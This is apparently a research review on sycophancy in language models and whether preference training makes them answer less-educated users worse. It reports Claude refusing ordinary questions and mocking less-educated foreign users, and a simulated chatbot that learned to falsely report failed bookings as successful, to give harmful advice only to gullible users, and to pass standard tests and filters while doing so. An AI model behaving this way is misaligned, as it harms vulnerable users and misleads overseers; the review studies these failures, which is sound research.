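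A confident claim can sway a model even when the speaker's credentials add little. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) measures how much each part of a prompt contributes to a model's choice when a named academic backs a wrong answer. In four of the five models, the academic's assertion had more influence relative to the biography when the model chose the wrong answer than when it didn't. The fifth showed no clear difference. This fits the high rate of agreement with bare opinions in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment.

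Joswin and colleagues go further and describe authority as erasing a model's knowledge. They trained probes to identify the correct option from the model's activations on prompts without a hint. When a physician's hint changed the model's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. But the model had originally answered these questions correctly, so the probes could have learned to predict which letter it was about to choose. They would then fail whenever that letter changed, even if the model's medical knowledge was intact.

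One of their examples suggests that a model can reach the correct answer and still defer. Gemma correctly worked out that a patient with untreated diabetes would have low bicarbonate in the urine, then chose the physician's option, in which it was high. Letting a model reason does not reliably prevent deference, but it can help a knowledgeable reader spot the contradiction.

### Profiles and memory

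Many chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later prompts, so a user's background can affect an answer long after the user mentioned it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 14 models and 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

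A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase did not come merely from adding a biography. Perhaps a matching profile makes the user's claims more believable, since the message and the profile describe the same person. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.87 points instead of 6.97. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the test measures how sensitive models are to such profiles, not how often memory misleads real users.

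*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 college students, who talked to a chatbot about whatever they liked for two weeks and made 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts in which the user had behaved badly, according to the Reddit community where the stories were first posted. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

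| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a memory profile | Change with the full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

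For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Some of the effect does not depend on the user, since unrelated synthetic conversations made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 9 points more.

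The researchers found no significant association between sycophancy and users' gender or political views, the only demographics they examined. Every participant was in college, so the study can't show whether a memory of someone's limited schooling would have a different effect. Requests for advice about personal conflicts also lack a clear factual answer, unlike the question about statues.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included education as one of ten attributes in its user profiles. Across 13 models, adding profiles and remembered conversations worsened sycophancy scores by an average of 61.7%. This is the change in the score, not the share of answers that were sycophantic. The paper also reports that profiles reduced accuracy more than remembered conversations did on questions about arithmetic, common sense and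 general knowledge, whose answers should not depend on the user. Because each profile combined education with age, income, health and other traits, the results don't show which traits made the answers worse.

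## How optimization turns a tilted reward into targeted behavior

Language models can infer how expert a user is, but reinforcement learning makes them act on that inference only if doing so earns more reward. How much their answers change depends on the difference in reward, the strength of the optimization and how the models answered beforehand.

### From reward margins to answers

The training objective favors high scores and penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If optimization succeeds completely, the resulting policy is

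π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

In the invented statue example, the true answer had a margin of +1.27 on expert-style prompts and −0.32 on novice-style ones because people mostly rated prompts written in their own style. If the starting model gives the true answer and "white" equally often, and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the true answer by exp(1.27/0.2), about 570, for expert-style prompts and by exp(−0.32/0.2), about 0.2, for novice-style ones. The policy then gives the true answer 99.8% of the time to people who write like experts and 17% of the time to people who write like novices.

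| β | Expert-style prompts (+1.27) | Novice-style prompts (−0.32) | Novice-style prompts if novices are right 55% of the time (+0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 42% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 34% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 17% | 92% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 4% | 99% |

With β at 1, the policy gives the true answer exactly as often as raters preferred it. A smaller β makes the policy give the answer most raters preferred almost every time, even if the majority was modest and whether or not that answer is true. If novices are right slightly more often than not, stronger optimization therefore helps them. The gap between how often experts and novices get the true answer shrinks from 21 percentage points at β = 1 to about 8 at β = 0.2, because experts' prompts already get it almost every time.

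The value 0.2 is only an illustration. Multiplying all the scores by five has the same effect as dividing β by five, so β means little without the scale of the reward model's scores. Real training also stops short of the ideal policy.

The starting model matters just as much. If it answers "white" to novice-style prompts only 1% of the time, the same margin and β raise this rate to about 5%, while a starting rate of 10% rises to about 36%. The same reward therefore leads to far fewer wrong answers in a model that reliably gave the right answer before preference training.

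Developers can also use a reward model without this kind of training. In best-of-N sampling, they have the policy write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The size of the margin may not matter here. If every "white" answer outscores every "painted" answer for novice-style prompts, even narrowly, developers will keep a "white" answer whenever the candidates include one. A model that writes "white" 1% of the time has a more than 25% chance of writing it at least once in 32 attempts.

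### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues prove six theorems about this process. Their subject is agreement with a false belief that the user states or implies, but the first three theorems hold for any behavior that can be scored, including repeating a misconception to people who seem uneducated. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.)

Theorem 1 gives the exact change in how common a behavior becomes. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Then

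rate after training − rate before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is over answers from the starting model. The behavior becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have larger values of exp(r/β) on average. If the starting rate is p, the change equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) among answers with and without the behavior. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost never or almost always shows the behavior. This is why the misconception in the statue example gained 33 percentage points when it started at 50% but only about 4 when it started at 1%.

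Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the rest. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and score 1. The other half correct the user, and 99% of these corrections score 0, but 1% are so well written that they score 3. At β = 1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to about 70%. At β = 0.2, where optimization is stronger, it falls below 1%, because the policy now mostly produces the corrections that score 3. Strong optimization can also favor falsehoods in the same way, if a few are persuasive enough to score very high.

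With weak optimization, these extremes matter less. By Theorem 2, agreement then increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Theorem 3 covers best-of-N sampling, where the change is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

and U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. As N grows, only answers near the top of the range still count.

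Theorems 4 and 5 relate the reward scores to the raters' choices. The relevant bias appears only in mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Each mixed pair has log-odds ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. If a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, then by Theorem 4 the agreeing answers have a higher average score if and only if the average of these log-odds is positive.

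If raters strongly reject blatant errors, this can outweigh their mild preference for agreement, even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so obviously wrong that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so weak optimization would reduce agreement.

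Real preferences seldom fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and a mixture of experts and novices may not fit it even when each group does on its own. Theorem 5 shows that the result still holds if the bias is large enough compared with the error in the fit. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, an average log-odds above 0.22 in favor of the agreeing answer guarantees it a higher average score. A log-odds of 0.22 corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer about 56% of the time.

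Shapira and colleagues define this bias separately for each prompt, so raters can favor opposite answers to the same question depending on which side the user takes. The worry about Jimmy would apply only if the bias followed a slightly different pattern, favoring the misconception on prompts that sound like his and opposing it on prompts that sound like the neuroscientist's. The theorems allow for this, but the paper doesn't examine whether it happens.

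The remedy in Theorem 6 subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement on a prompt is β · ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the statue example, a penalty of 0.32 on "white" would be enough to keep the policy as accurate on novice-style prompts as it was before training, but would not make it more accurate. A developer would also need a way to detect agreement with a false belief. Jimmy states no belief in his plain question, so the detector would have to recognize the misconception itself, which the raters failed to do. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

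They did test whether the reward model's preferences predict the direction of change, using their factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored agreement higher on a similar share of these prompts. They then split the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher and applied best-of-N sampling to a language model other than the one that wrote the test answers. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others.

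This confirms that the tilt carries over from one model's answers to another's. The test is not very demanding, though, because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the winners. The researchers had told the first model either to support the user or to correct them, so some of the tilt may reflect an encouraging tone rather than agreement. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

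The effect of a small bias can also keep growing. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, the gap in inappropriate agreement between opposing rubrics was 1.07 percentage points after 250 training steps, 1.66 after 500, and larger still when training stopped.

### Learning to target a few users

Williams and colleagues showed in a simulation that a policy can learn to treat some users worse than others, which the evidence above does not show. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, talk to users played by another copy of the same model, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations. Their training method, KTO, learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't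 need pairs of replies to compare.

In some settings every user rewarded bad behavior. In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all cases.

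The therapy setting tested whether the chatbot would target particular users. Users described problems such as gambling, drinking or an urge to steal, and each message came with a short profile of the user. Most users rewarded sound advice. A minority rewarded encouragement to go ahead, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. When two prompts differed only in the user's character traits, it gave harmful advice to the gullible user but not to the independent one.

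Such a small group can have so much influence partly because the selection compares different users' ratings, which a Bradley–Terry model never does. If the 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the conversations marked thumbs-up.

In follow-up experiments, half the users were exploitable, and the researchers varied the cues that distinguished them from the rest. In one version, the only cue was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a model more careful at first. In another version, there was no profile and the messages gave only subtle hints. The model had trouble telling the two groups apart after one message but not after two. When the opening messages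 were the same for both groups, so that only the later conversation could reveal the difference, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the rest.

The color experiment is the most relevant to Jimmy. It shows that a policy can learn to use a cue without understanding why it matters, as long as the cue predicts which answers earn approval. Education or writing style could work as well as a favorite color if people with less schooling actually reward different answers.

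### Tests and safeguards that missed the harm

The researchers ran standard tests on the trained models. Two measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its quiz answers when the user suggested one, and whether it praised a text more when the user liked it or had written it. A third measured toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful behavior. When only 2% of the therapy users had done so, the scores did not differ at all from the original model's. The test prompts contained neither the situations nor the user traits that triggered the behavior. A test that averages over all users could miss worse answers to less educated users for the same reason.

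Adding examples from HH-RLHF or a similar safety dataset to the training data had little effect on the harmful behavior. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the therapy model still learned to harm exploitable users. However, its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

Filtering worked somewhat better. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none worked best in every setting. With a filter in place, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking, for instance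 by mentioning bad weather at the destination. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

Factual errors may be easier to filter out than omissions. A judge with the information that the statues were painted can reject the answer "white" no matter who asked. But if the policy learns to leave out a complication when Jimmy asks, each short answer may look acceptable by itself, and the judge would have to compare it with the answers other users receive.

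### How realistic the simulation is

Williams and colleagues built the connection between users' traits and ratings into their experiment, so their results show that training can exploit such a connection but not that one exists among real users. They say they wanted to show that the behavior can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Some details are clearly artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. Harmful behavior also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to one small model.

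The exploitable users also wanted something specific and rewarded it consistently. People who ask about statues may have no strong feelings about the answer, and few real users rate answers. Weaker and rarer feedback would give a policy less to learn from, although Williams and colleagues found little sign that the targeting faded as the exploitable group shrank.

The most important difference between the simulation and ordinary preference training is who gives the feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn to mislead raters in general but not that some are easier to mislead than others. They name one exception, Anthropic's early method, in which crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages. The simulation also doesn't cover hired raters who choose the answers they think would suit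 each user. Those choices would teach a policy the raters' assumptions about people like Jimmy.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of real user feedback going wrong is the withdrawn update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was flattering users, validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

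In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave a longer account of the update, which combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the new signal from users' ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

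OpenAI's tests had not clearly shown a problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. The user trials measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. If users rate a flattering answer too highly, the flattery will look like an improvement in such a trial.

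The episode is good evidence that a widely used model can become much more agreeable after a training change that includes user feedback. It provides little evidence about whether the model responded to users' competence, because OpenAI reported no comparison of novices and experts, and a general shift toward agreement would explain its account. Memory could help a model tell users apart, but OpenAI said only that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse and that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

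Combining reward signals could produce targeting even if the main reward doesn't depend on who is asking. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores the true answer 0.5 points above the misconception for all users. A second reward, learned from users' ratings, scores the misconception higher by 0.3 points when an expert asks and by 1 point when a novice does. If the developer gives the second reward a weight of 0.8, the true answer scores 0.26 points higher overall for experts but 0.3 points lower for novices. With a weight below 0.5, it would score higher for both. Developers should therefore check the combined reward for different kinds of users, not only its average.

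### User feedback and training stages in 2026

Meta had a similar experience with user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that models predicting thumbs-up ratings and continued conversations agreed well with the company's ordinary reward model when used to compare chatbots, but were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor learned to favor flattery. Users also tended to reward the final answer rather than the clarifying questions before it, which favored long replies over asking what the user meant.

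That second bias could especially harm novices, whose questions may need clarification more often, though the Meta team did not examine this. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using these predictors for direct reinforcement learning and kept them as an additional score for ranking candidate answers. This limits their influence but doesn't remove it, because ranking also favors answers that the predictors score too highly.

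In real ratings, some users also seem to approve of answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or write personal messages that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

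They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and on invented prompts it sometimes preferred the riskier answer. This makes the exploitable users in the simulation more believable. But the analysis did not compare users by education, and the ratings do not show what a model trained on them would learn. Users may also have had good reasons to value some of these conversations.

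*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to blaming preference training for sycophancy. The study covers three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives sycophancy scores, in percent, just before and just after the stage that used preference data.

| What the test measures | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
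|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattering or evasive replies to personal questions | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the flattery and agreement with opinions was already there after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so even training without human ratings may increase sycophancy.

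These results are compatible with the theorems, which predict more agreement only when the reward favors it and take the starting model's behavior as given. They count against the assumption that raters are the main source of sycophancy in every model. But the three pipelines used DPO and a related method on preference pairs, and did not repeatedly collect new ratings from users as Williams and colleagues' simulation did. The scores are also averages over all prompts, which can stay flat while a model gets better for some users and worse for others. Demir and colleagues, for example, found that demographic gaps in answers grew during reinforcement learning.

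Researchers could test this directly by asking each of the same public checkpoints the statue question twice, once with Jimmy's introduction and once with the neuroscientist's. They could then see at which training stage, if any, the answers begin to differ in accuracy.

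## Accuracy and refusals when the user seems less educated

Several teams have asked language models the same questions while presenting the user as more or less educated. Their results vary with the model, the questions and how the prompt describes the user.

### The first test

Perez and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2022. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and placed a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before each question. They reported that models gave more wrong answers to the uneducated user, and called this sandbagging. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite the 2022 work for the idea that raters' mistakes might be the cause.

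Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the experiment by Perez and colleagues used a single set of questions, tested models that were not publicly available, and included no results without a biography. A gap in accuracy between the two users could therefore mean that one biography lowered accuracy or that the other raised it. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, add that Perez and colleagues did not describe their setup fully enough for anyone to repeat it exactly.

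### Accuracy with and without a biography

A study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, released in 2024 and published in a fuller version in 2026, added the missing baseline and a second set of questions. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all from the first half of 2024, on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, all multiple-choice. They had GPT-4 write most of the biographies by asking it for a first-person paragraph by someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", in some cases with poor English.

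On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users than when given no biography. They also did worse for users with poor English, and worst for the user with both little education and poor English. On the science questions, Claude was less accurate for both less educated users, Llama showed a weakly significant drop only for the one with poor English, and GPT-4's small drops could be due to chance.

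These biographies differed in more than education, so the researchers also wrote pairs that kept the hobbies and other details the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these pairs.

| Model and questions | No biography | Educated American | Less educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
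| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3-8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 shows no significant effect of education here. Claude does worse for both less educated users, but the size of the gap depends heavily on nationality. The gap between the two American users is about 2.4 percentage points on each question set, or about 20 misconception questions and 24 science questions. The gap between the two Iranian users is 11 points on the misconception questions and more than 25 on the science questions.

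Llama's accuracy on science fell by 12 to 23 points with every biography, and it was higher for the less educated American than for the educated one. Most of the biographies improved its accuracy on misconceptions. Llama seems to have reacted more to the presence of a biography than to the user's schooling.

A further experiment compared men and women from the United States, Iran and China. This time GPT-4 did show an effect, answering about 96% of science questions correctly for highly educated users and 94% for less educated ones. Claude's accuracy on science fell from 92.9% for a highly educated Iranian man to 79.8% for a less educated one. But the researchers adapted the highly educated users' biographies from those of real doctoral students, while GPT-4 wrote the less educated users' biographies, so the two sets differed in who wrote them as well as in the users' education.

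Accuracy may depend heavily on whether a person or a language model wrote the user's biography. Llama answered about 89% of the science questions correctly for an American man whose biography came from a real doctoral student, but only 67% for the educated American in the table, whose biography came from a language model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say they found no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. In the 2024 version of the study, they acknowledge that generated biographies caricature their subjects and may exaggerate the results.

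### Refusals and mockery

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.61% when given no biography. Neither trait had much effect alone, with refusal rates of 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused fewer than 2% of questions from any group.

The study counts refusals as incorrect answers, so part of Claude's low accuracy for less educated foreign users comes from refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude refused to answer some questions about nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs, weapons, Judaism and the attacks of September 11, 2001 when the user seemed less educated and came from Iran or Russia. It answered the same questions for other users.

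The researchers judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending, patronizing or mocking. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. In one reply, Claude wrote that the question's terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village."

### A replication that found no difference

Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether five published claims about prompts, including one about sandbagging, would hold in a slightly different setup, and expected that they would not. In June 2024 they gave six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, 750 tasks from five collections. The tasks covered common sense, arithmetic, science, yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The researchers selected them by hand because many of the originals contained errors.

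Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average, whether the biography described an educated or an uneducated user. The models were 0.1 points more accurate for the uneducated user than for the educated one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The number of answers limits what this result can rule out. With 750 tasks and six models, each biography produced 4,500 answers. If about 80% of answers are correct and the answers are independent, the experiment would probably have detected an average gap of two or three points across the models. For a single model, the gap would have had to be about six points, so the experiment could easily have missed one as small as the 2.4 points that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found between Claude's two American users.

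In the example that Vaugrante and colleagues print, the uneducated user is an American, Leroy Jackson from Memphis, who left school after third grade, whereas Claude's accuracy in the original study fell most for less educated foreigners. The replication also let models reason before giving a final answer, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues told models to answer only with one of the options.

The two studies may also differ because the user's apparent education affects answers about popular misconceptions more than answers to reasoning tasks. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users on the 437 questions labeled "adversarial", which target weaknesses in a model's truthfulness, but not on the other 380. This is what one would expect if the models adapt to the user when a question involves a false belief but otherwise answer normally. The puzzles in the replication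 also have tempting wrong answers, but the models solved nearly all of them, which left little room for a difference between users.

Claude's results don't fit this explanation. Claude did about equally badly on both parts of TruthfulQA, and it lost accuracy on science questions, where few people firmly believe any of the wrong options. The studies are compatible, but an effect limited to popular misconceptions can explain only part of the difference between them. A proper test would put the same biographies before both kinds of questions and use enough questions to detect a small gap.

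Other tests have found the opposite pattern. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a study of drug-safety questions, ChatGPT-4o did worse for highly educated users, and a medical version of Llama 3 was more accurate for people with less education than for postgraduates. A user's education can evidently change the answers without consistently favoring educated users. Similarly, models tend to defer to apparent experts, which can hurt those experts when they are wrong.

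*ConsistencyAI* (2025) instead measures whether a model presents the same facts to different users. This makes open-ended answers easier to test, but a model that told everyone the same false claim would still look perfectly consistent.

### Names, dialects and imperfect English

Real users seldom begin by describing their schooling, but a chatbot may have stored their name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, generated new answers to real ChatGPT prompts as if people with different first names had sent them. GPT-4o then graded GPT-4o mini's answers on nine qualities, including accuracy and completeness. The grades did not differ significantly between names associated with men and women, or among names associated with four racial groups.

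The answers differed slightly in style. When GPT-4o saw any difference between them, it more often judged the one written for a woman's name to be simpler. Women's names scored 52.1%, where 50% would mean no difference. GPT-4o's judgments of simplicity agreed only moderately with human raters' judgments. The study offers some reassurance about gender and race, but it doesn't test the worry about Jimmy, because it did not examine socioeconomic status and changing a name doesn't change the user's writing style.

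Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, examined whether models respond to an identity the user states or to one the user's language implies. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, Singaporean or white sales executive. Other prompts had no biography but were phrased in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

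Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for the man who said he was Black than for the man who said he was white, and this gap nearly disappeared when dialect replaced the biography. Leaving out the biography apparently made most of the difference, since Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to the man who said he was Black, 116 to the request in African American English, and 95 to the request in standard English with no biography. This is a simpler explanation than the one Haq and Saldías give, which is that dialect acts as a "dialect jailbreak" that gets around safety training.

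Almost 98% of Gemma's failures were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, so many may have come from misinterpreting the task rather than classifying it as dangerous. The study also compared answers with Wikipedia's wording without checking their facts. But it does show that a stated identity can have an effect that the corresponding dialect does not, so results from biographies may not apply to people who reveal their background only through their writing.

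Less fluent writing itself leads to worse answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a language model translate real Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English of varying quality. They set separate levels from 1 to 4 for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and spelling and punctuation. Another language model then graded answers from 34 open models on a five-point scale.

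When a prompt was one level better on a given trait, the answer's grade was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.21 points. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but poorly organized prompts with limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses.

Some of this gap may come from missing information. At the lowest level of content, the instructions asked for a translation with vague ideas and little grasp of the topic. The judge graded the answers against a better translation that the models never saw, so the models may have been graded on details missing from their prompts. Human readers found that the translations generally preserved the meaning, with an average score of 4.13 out of 5, but some of it may still have been lost. The tasks were also forms of writing and editing, so the lower grades do not show that the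 models told less fluent users more falsehoods.

### Patients in their own words

Medical questions allow a better test of accuracy. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician writing notes, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who spoke of family, tradition and illness in metaphors. Three physicians checked 100 of the cases and found no missing or altered facts.

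Twelve open models answered correctly 63.5% of the time for the clinical version, 54.6% for the patient under financial strain and 53.1% for the third version. On average, the two patient versions led to 26% more errors than the clinical one. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinical version had "no hallucinations". Eight of eleven models made the right diagnosis from the clinical version, but eight of eleven chose a different dementia, one known for causing hallucinations, when given the patient's words.

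The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and the language model wrote them with a setting that produces more varied text. Singh and colleagues found that length did not explain the errors. In 84 of the retellings, the model added the original case word for word after the patient's story, and accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than on the clinical versions. Missing facts can't explain that difference, but distracting details might.

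Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap. Having the model first rewrite the story as a clinical case and then answer from that version alone helped more, reducing the gap from 9.8 points to 4.7 in the eleven models that could do this. The same model could therefore often extract the relevant facts when that was its only task. However, rewriting also removed the patient's money worries and family circumstances, so the result doesn't show whether the models misread the language or reacted to the person it described.

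Either way, the models had more trouble working out the correct diagnosis from the patients' words. This differs from the worry about Jimmy, in which a model repeats a user's popular misconception to please them.

Smaller changes in tone can also affect the advice patients get. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares five models' advice with that of physicians after rewriting patients' messages to sound less certain. In one example about stomach pain, the new wording led to advice to use more medical resources than the patient needed. In another, about difficulty swallowing, it led to advice that left out necessary care. The physicians' majority opinion did not change in either case. An effect that goes in both directions could make advice less accurate for hesitant patients without consistently giving them less care.

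None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The 2026 studies used mainly open models, along with GPT-4o from 2024, so we don't know whether Jimmy would get less accurate answers from the best chatbots today. If a model rarely gets textbook questions wrong for anyone, any gap between users on multiple-choice tests will be small. The model could still leave out a warning or misread an informal account of symptoms, and those tests wouldn't detect either mistake.

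### What could cause worse answers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggested that the models had learned raters' mistakes in preference training, but they did not test this. Similar results could also come from stereotypes in pretraining text, caution toward users who seem vulnerable, or role-play triggered by the biographies.

Raters' mistakes fit best with the finding that GPT-4 and Llama did worse for less educated users mainly on questions that target misconceptions. But comparing matched biographies shows little effect of education for those mistakes to explain. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's accuracy differed by less than one point between the two American users. Llama was 2.8 points less accurate for the less educated American than for the educated one, but 1.7 points more accurate for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one.

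Raters' mistakes also can't easily explain why Claude treated people with the same education differently. Raters who know little about ancient statues, for example, wouldn't teach a model to give an Iranian scientist worse answers than a Chinese one. On TruthfulQA, Claude answered 82.2% of questions correctly for a Chinese man with a doctoral student's biography and 75.8% for an Iranian man with similar schooling. Averaged across the three countries, it also did significantly worse for women than for men, although only the names differed.

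Stereotypes could more easily explain differences by nationality and gender. Internet text contains prejudices about who is knowledgeable, and a model that learns to continue such text may learn to lower the quality of a conversation to match its participants. Models in Zhou and colleagues' study mirrored poor organization, which looks like this kind of imitation.

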